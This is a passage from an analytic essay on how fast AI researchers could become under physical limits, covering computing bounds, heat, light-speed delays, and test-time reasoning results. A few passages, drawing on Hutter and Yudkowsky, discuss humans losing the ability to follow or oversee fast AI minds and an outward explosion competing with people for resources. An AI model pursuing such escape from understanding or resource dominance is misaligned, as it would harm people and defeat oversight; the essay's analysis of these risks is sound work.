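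To use all its energy for computing, this computer would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus and electromagnetic forces carrying out the operations. He estimated that a kilogram of it could perform 10^40 operations per second, which still allows 80 doublings.

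The amount of information has a limit too. The Bekenstein bound states that a system of radius R and energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Sandberg gives the result for one kilogram with a radius of one metre as about 10^43 bits. Lloyd's laptop, at one litre, would hold about 10^31. Neither would hold back a speed explosion, because a faster researcher doesn't need more memory. The 405-billion-weight language model discussed earlier takes up less than 10^13 bits, so a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit per nucleus could store more than a trillion copies.

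### How fast could a single mind think?

Lloyd's figure is a limit on total computing. Dividing the energy among more logic gates makes each gate slower and leaves the total unchanged. In his laptop, each bit could flip 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop's 10 centimetres, so a bit could flip billions of times while waiting for a signal from the other side. The machine would therefore be extremely parallel. Only a black hole could do all its computing serially, and a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds.

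When a chain of thought draws on the whole mind, signal delay limits its speed more than the number of operations does. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, and light travels three million times faster. An artificial mind the size of a brain and organised like one could therefore gain about 21 doublings in speed before reaching the limit set by the speed of light. A machine that was smaller, or that needed fewer signals across its full width, could gain more.

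The figure for language models is similar. If the chips in Davies and colleagues' model fitted into 10 centimetres and exchanged data at the speed of light, the 378 exchanges needed for each token would limit output to eight million tokens per second, or 2.4 million times the speed of human speech. That is about 12 doublings beyond what the present delays allow.

Heat makes such a compact machine difficult to build. Suppose human-speed thought takes 10^16 operations per second, which would use about 7 kilowatts at the H100's efficiency. An H100 gives off 86 watts per square centimetre. A 10-centimetre cube that lost heat at the same rate through its surface could get rid of 52 kilowatts, so it could think only seven times as fast as a human. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit, it could think about 1,500 times as fast as a human. The speed of light would become the tighter limit only when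 efficiency was within a factor of about 50 of Landauer's minimum.

A larger machine has more surface to lose heat through, but its signals have further to travel. At the H100's efficiency, the fastest design is a cube about 7.5 metres wide that thinks 40,000 times as fast as a human and uses nearly 300 megawatts. At the limit for present chip technology, which is 200 times as efficient, the cube is about 1.3 metres wide and thinks 240,000 times as fast as a human, only about a sixfold increase in speed. These figures assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips and that only light and heat slow them down, so no real design would come close. But they show that a limit on energy efficiency does not by itself limit the speed of thought, because an owner can pay for more power.

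The efficiency limit matters more for the number of researchers. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, the same money would buy only 11 times as much computing.

Reversible computing also does less for speed than for total computing. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) analysed how much a computer can do if all its heat must leave through its surface. The total rate of computing grows with the surface area A for ordinary, irreversible computing, and with √(AV) for reversible computing, where V is the volume.

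The second result comes from how reversible gates lose energy. A gate running at rate f gives off heat in proportion to f², so a machine filled with gates produces heat in proportion to Vf², where V is its volume. It can shed heat only in proportion to its surface area A, so each gate can run at a rate of at most √(A/V), up to a constant. Multiplying by V gives a total computing rate proportional to √(AV). If a reversible computer doubles in width, its total computing rises 5.7-fold, compared with fourfold for an irreversible one, but each gate runs 29% slower. Reversible computing therefore suits a large population of researchers better than a few very fast ones.

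### When would the researchers reach the limit?

Porter's millionfold speed limit barely changed the timing of Yudkowsky's series, and the same is true of other ceilings. By the time the researchers are n doublings above human speed, 4 × 2^(−n) years remain before the end of year four. The table shows when they would reach each ceiling if all the improvement went into speed:

| Ceiling | Improvement allowed | Doublings | When the series reaches it |
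|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of present chip technology | 200-fold | 7.6 | after 3.98 years |
| Light instead of nerve signals, or Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | about 21 | about a minute before year four |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^24-fold | 80 | 10^−16 seconds before year four |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 5 × 10^34-fold | 115 | 3 × 10^−27 seconds before year four |

If the ceiling is Lloyd's limit rather than a 200-fold speedup, the process ends about a week later. Under the argument's own premises, then, physical limits determine how fast the researchers become but hardly affect when they reach their top speed. Lloyd calculated that computers improving at the rate of Moore's law would take 250 years to get from their level in 2000 to his limit.

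The last two rows also show how unrealistic the premises become. In 3 × 10^−27 seconds, light crosses less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, so nobody could move a researcher onto a new machine in that time. If each new generation of chips took half a year to arrive, 115 doublings would take 60 years, and the timing would depend heavily on the height of the ceiling.

Progress might also slow down before it stopped. In his review of singularity models, Sandberg includes logistic growth, in which improvement becomes harder as a quantity approaches its maximum. The same idea changes the continuous equation for speed to

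ds/dt = ks²(1 − s/S),

where S is the ceiling. If S is 200, researchers reach 90% of it after 2.98 years, less than six weeks later than they would without the slowdown. A ceiling delays the early doublings very little, and those take up most of the time.

### Can a Zeno machine reach infinity?

A Zeno machine is an imaginary computer that performs its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter, its third in an eighth, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps within one second, just as the researchers complete infinitely many doublings within four years. The mathematician Hermann Weyl described the idea in 1927. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow such a machine, but that modern physics raises severe barriers.

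The Margolus–Levitin bound sets one limit. A step takes at least h/4E, where E is the machine's energy, so halving the minimum time requires doubling the energy. The machine also has to become smaller, because a signal must cross the working part within the step. Once a step takes about 10^−43 seconds, that much energy in that small a space should form a black hole. A Zeno machine would reach this point after about 142 steps. Physicists have no established theory of what happens at this scale, so the exact number is uncertain, but there is no way in known physics to continue the series.

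Sandberg mentions one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe provides unlimited information processing before its final moment. But astronomers have found that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and researchers could not make it collapse by designing better chips.

### Inward and outward explosions

A process that stops at a physical limit can still change the world enormously. Hutter argues that turning the Earth into the best computer physics allows would reasonably approximate a true singularity. He calls matter that computes this well "computronium". He also distinguishes two ways computing could grow.

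In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer until it is computronium. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter until they have used all they can reach. Yudkowsky's researchers need an inward explosion, because more of the same computers would not make them faster. Hutter thinks people outside the computers could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, though they would soon stop understanding it. An outward explosion would threaten them because they would have to compete with it for resources.

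AI computing is currently growing both by using more power and by using it more efficiently, and power use is growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025, while the energy efficiency of the hardware was improving by about 40% a year. Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. It thinks that share could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000.

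An outward explosion eventually has to slow down because nothing travels faster than light. Sandberg points out that the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time. After 100 years of expansion at light speed, the next doubling would take 26 years, and after 1,000 years it would take 260. Lloyd applied his bounds to the whole universe in *Computational capacity of the universe* and still obtained a finite number of operations.

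The researchers would also find it harder to communicate as they spread out. To a mind running three million times as fast as a human, a message traveling at the speed of light would seem to take more than two days to reach the other side of the Earth, six weeks to reach the Moon, and 47 years to reach the Sun.

As Chalmers expected, physics allows thought far faster than a human's, since light travels millions of times faster than nerve signals. The brain is closer to the physical limit on energy efficiency than to the limit on speed. If it performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second on 20 watts, it is 35 to 350 times as efficient as an H100, and 60,000 to 600,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows, by Forethought's estimate. AI researchers on present chips could become much faster than people, but they would need far more power.

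## What could researchers who are faster but no smarter achieve?

Suppose AI researchers reach a million times human speed but think no better than good human researchers. Each calendar day would give them about 2,700 years to work. They could make enormous progress on problems that human-quality minds can solve by thinking alone. They would gain much less wherever they had to wait for new information, and nothing on problems that no human-quality mind could solve. But speed and quality of thought are partly interchangeable, because a mind with more time can often find a better answer.

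### Speeding up the thinker, the surroundings or both

Hutter distinguishes a thinker, which he calls the agent, from the environment it observes and acts on. Extra computing power could speed up either.

If an agent and its environment speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and the agent notices only that the world outside has slowed down. Hutter compares this to falling into a black hole, but in reverse. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, while distant observers see the fall go on forever. In a speed explosion, insiders experience endless time during a period that is finite for outside observers.

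If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it gets fewer observations per subjective year. At a thousand times human speed, an AI researcher who receives one test result a day would have 2.7 subjective years between results. Hutter expects such an agent to become more reflective and make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much it can do with so little information. For example, ten yes-or-no results cannot single out one theory from more than 1,024 equally plausible ones, however long the researcher studies the results.

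If only the environment speeds up, the agent has the opposite problem. A researcher at human speed whose laboratory ran a thousand times faster would get a result every 86 seconds. The researcher would make better-informed decisions but have less time to reason about each result. Hutter gives the example of slow colleagues. Speeding them up would improve your output, although to you it would feel the same as being slowed down yourself. He expects a limit here too, because an agent with limited computing power can search only so much information.

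In mathematics and much software research, the environment is itself a program running on the same chips as the researchers, so both would speed up together. In chip-making, the researchers would speed up much more than their physical experiments.

### Would outsiders still recognise intelligence?

Hutter thinks people outside the computers would soon lose track of what was happening inside. At first they could record the fast minds and replay them in slow motion. But if those minds ran at a thousand times human speed, one day's activity would take 2.7 years to watch, so the viewers would fall further behind every day. Eventually their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties.

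He adds an argument from information theory. A society of programs would have good reasons to compress its data, such as saving memory. Compression replaces regularities with shorter descriptions, so perfectly compressed data has no regularities left and looks exactly like random noise. Too much information can be just as useless. A library of every possible book contains no information, because it doesn't help readers tell the true books from the false ones. The fast minds could send people summaries at a pace they could follow, but the capacity of the human brain would still limit how much people understood.

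This argument is strongest for minds that become smarter as well as faster. Hutter says that if intelligence had an upper limit not far above the human level, outsiders could understand what was happening from slow-motion recordings. The same should be true of researchers who stay at human quality. Given a decoded record, people could understand any one of their arguments, but they could never read them all. People could also judge the results without following the reasoning, for example by running a new chip or having a computer check a proof.

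### The dog, the chimpanzee and tic-tac-toe

Vinge doubted that speed could make up for poor thinking. In his 1993 essay, also posted online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". He allows that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a similar argument, made by the AI researcher Toby Walsh in 2016, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much we speed up its thinking.

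In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size. If achievement depended only on brain size multiplied by time, a chimpanzee could do in four years what a human does in one. It cannot, and Yudkowsky concludes that making minds faster, larger, more numerous or better designed brings different kinds of gain.

These examples show that extra time is of almost no use to a mind below some threshold, but not that human-quality researchers are below the threshold for designing better computers. Humans have already designed many generations of chips, so AI researchers who matched them would start well above the level at which dogs and chimpanzees fail. The analogy would apply only if some later generation of chips required ideas as far beyond humans as chess is beyond a dog.

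Extra speed also becomes useless once a problem is fully solved, as in tic-tac-toe. The game can go in only 255,168 ways, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds. After that, a player a million times faster would still only draw against another perfect player. In chess, extra speed continues to help. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Computer design is more like chess and Go than tic-tac-toe, at least until chips get close to their physical limits.

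### The case for speed

The best evidence that speed alone is valuable comes from human history. Human brains have hardly changed in the last thousand years, but people have gone from building windmills to building nuclear reactors. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that the obvious difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first was time, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Researchers who worked at a thousand times human speed would have a thousand years of thinking time in one calendar year.

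*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, points out that some human groups have dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, without much difference in their brains. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors. Disease and local allies also helped the Spanish, so the example overstates what technology achieved. Still, a group thinking a thousand times faster could gain a lead of centuries within a year if it could build what it invented.

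Bostrom calls a mind that can do everything a human can, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". The blogger Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's best-known description in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, such a mind could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and a falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. (About an hour is more accurate for a cup falling from a table.) At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the mind might partly avoid long waits for physical events by being very small or living in a virtual world.

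Over a thousand years of human history, however, people did more than think. They built instruments and ran experiments, their numbers grew enormously, and each generation brought newcomers less attached to old ideas. A single mind might get stuck. Vinge guessed that a human-equivalent mind running very fast would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". But at a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years, and the mind's owners could then restart it from an earlier copy.

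Research may also have become less productive for reasons that affect the value of speeding up researchers differently from the value of adding more. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reader posting as PhilGoetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought the cause was limited attention, because scientists cannot absorb most of what their community produces. Another reader, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thought the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiments were fairly simple, but later ones were extremely difficult. If PhilGoetz is right, speeding up researchers is much better than adding more, since faster researchers also read faster. If the other reader is right, fast researchers would soon run out of easy discoveries too, but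 would have far more time for the hard ones.

The benefit would vary by field. Mathematicians need little besides time to think. Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that doubling the speed of every astronomer might only make them twice as frustrated about waiting for telescopes. In discussing intelligence, Chalmers argues that people care about particular abilities, such as doing science or making peace, and that an explosion in one ability improves another only if the two are correlated. A large increase in speed would likewise help some abilities much more than others.

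Faster researchers could also use their time to build smarter ones. Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, meaning the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever its creations can do. *Superintelligence 5* reports his view that speed, numbers and quality have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Chalmers describes a route in which copies of human brains running on fast hardware might create greater-than-human AI much sooner than people could, even though copying a brain more accurately would not make the copy smarter than the original.

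For a similar reason, Ord treats models in which AI systems improve only their efficiency as something of a lower bound. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that the systems could also work on their own intelligence. Even if that work brought only small gains, Chalmers would expect some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Does more thinking time produce better answers?

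Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and give the best answer they have found so far. Their answers usually improve the longer they run. Hutter notes that some of them would find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems with unlimited computing power. On more complex problems, especially ones that involve learning, their answers tend to stop improving before they reach the best possible one.

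Chess programs show how gradual the improvement can be. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that their ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. He asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If a machine's rate of progress were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of one million would progress only 20 times as fast as one with an intelligence of two. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than in a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

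Felten's argument targets Good's intelligence explosion and is weaker against the speed explosion. In a chess game, a faster player can use the extra speed only to choose better moves, while a faster researcher can also do more work. A chip designer working at a thousand times human speed solves a thousand times as many design problems per calendar year, even if the solutions are no better.

The rating scale is also logarithmic, so steady gains add up to a large advantage. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores about 64%. If each doubling of speed added 60 points, ten doublings would add 600, and the program would score about 97% against its original version.

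Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because researchers can keep the model the same and change only how long it thinks. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple method called budget forcing. The researchers shorten the thinking by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens, and lengthen it by adding "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish. The same model scored higher on reasoning tests when it thought for longer.

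According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model uses to think, so each doubling adds about the same amount of accuracy. Past a point that depends on the task, the returns fall sharply. They also found that a small model could match one with several times as many weights if its computing per question increased by the same factor, so extra thinking can, within limits, replace a larger model.

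Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured where the gains end for two open models with 32 billion weights. The table gives the results for the better one, DeepSeek-R1-32B, on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, along with the time it would need at 100 tokens per second:

| Tokens of thinking | Problems solved | Time at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 5 seconds |
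| 2,000 | 37.8% | 20 seconds |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 40 seconds |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 80 seconds |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 2 minutes |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Suppose the model has 20 seconds per problem. On a chip four times as fast, it could write 8,000 tokens instead of 2,000 and raise its score from 38% to 54%. Someone who saw only the answers and the time taken could not tell whether the model had become faster or smarter. Doubling the chip's speed again would add only one percentage point.

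The small decline at the end is about half a problem out of 60, so it is weak evidence that too much thinking does harm. On 198 difficult science questions, the decline was larger, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which the model had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, it had explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the right answer, 220, then rejected it as an overcount and answered 198. The best amount of thinking also depended on difficulty. In another mathematics test, it ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to about 7,500 for the hardest.

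More capable models show a similar pattern. *GIM* (2026) tested models on 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning. Raising the thinking setting from low to high improved several models' scores by 0.6 to 0.9 points, as much as the difference between two leading models. About three points separated the best model from the worst. But GPT 5.4 Pro, near the top of the ranking, gained only 0.012 points from the highest setting, too little to distinguish from chance. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that longer reasoning does not consistently improve the results of state-of-the-art models and sometimes makes them worse.

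In *GIM*, raising the thinking level from medium to high helped most with logic and mathematics, and much less with general knowledge. We would expect this from Hutter's analysis of a sped-up agent, because extra time lets a model reason further about what it knows but does not supply missing facts.

These limits may not apply to years of research. The tests measure how well a model answers one question in a single attempt, whereas researchers take notes, test their ideas, get criticism and start again. A model that gains nothing from thinking twice as long about one problem could still use the extra time to work on another.

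### Is there a strict line between speed and quality?

One way to distinguish speed from intelligence is to plot the quality of a mind's best answer against the number of steps it has taken. Running the mind on a faster chip moves it along this curve more quickly but leaves the curve unchanged. Improving how the mind thinks changes the curve, so that it rises more steeply or levels off higher. The curve is flat for a dog playing chess and reaches the top almost at once for a program playing tic-tac-toe. Chalmers's rule that speed alone does not count as intelligence means that only a change in the curve counts as a gain in intelligence.

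The distinction between speed and intelligence is clear in theory but hard to observe from behavior. Given a fixed deadline, a faster mind gives better answers whenever more thinking time would still improve them, just as a smarter mind would. Hutter adds a harder case, in which two programs always give the same answers but one uses a more efficient method and finishes sooner. If the faster program is not more intelligent, much of the progress in AI software has been progress in speed. If it is, it's unclear why the same program running on a faster chip should not count as more intelligent too.

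Nor can we define quality simply as what a mind could produce in unlimited time. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that, with endless time and paper, a person who could never understand linear algebra could simulate by hand a computer that was simulating the mathematician John von Neumann. The person would produce von Neumann's answers without understanding them. In practice, this would not be a useful substitute for intelligence, even at enormous speed. If one second of von Neumann's thought took 10^15 operations, and the person did one operation per second, simulating that second would take 32 million years. At a million times human speed, it would still take 32 calendar years.

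How much a speed explosion would also raise quality therefore depends on how long extra thinking keeps helping. If every doubling of speed improved the researchers' work by the same amount, Yudkowsky's series would bring equal improvements at ever shorter intervals, and quality would rise without limit within the same four years, even though nobody had improved how the researchers think. If the gains ran out as early as they did for DeepSeek-R1-32B, researchers who began with 2,000 tokens per problem would get the full benefit within three doublings. Later doublings would only let them do more work of the same quality, or the same work sooner.
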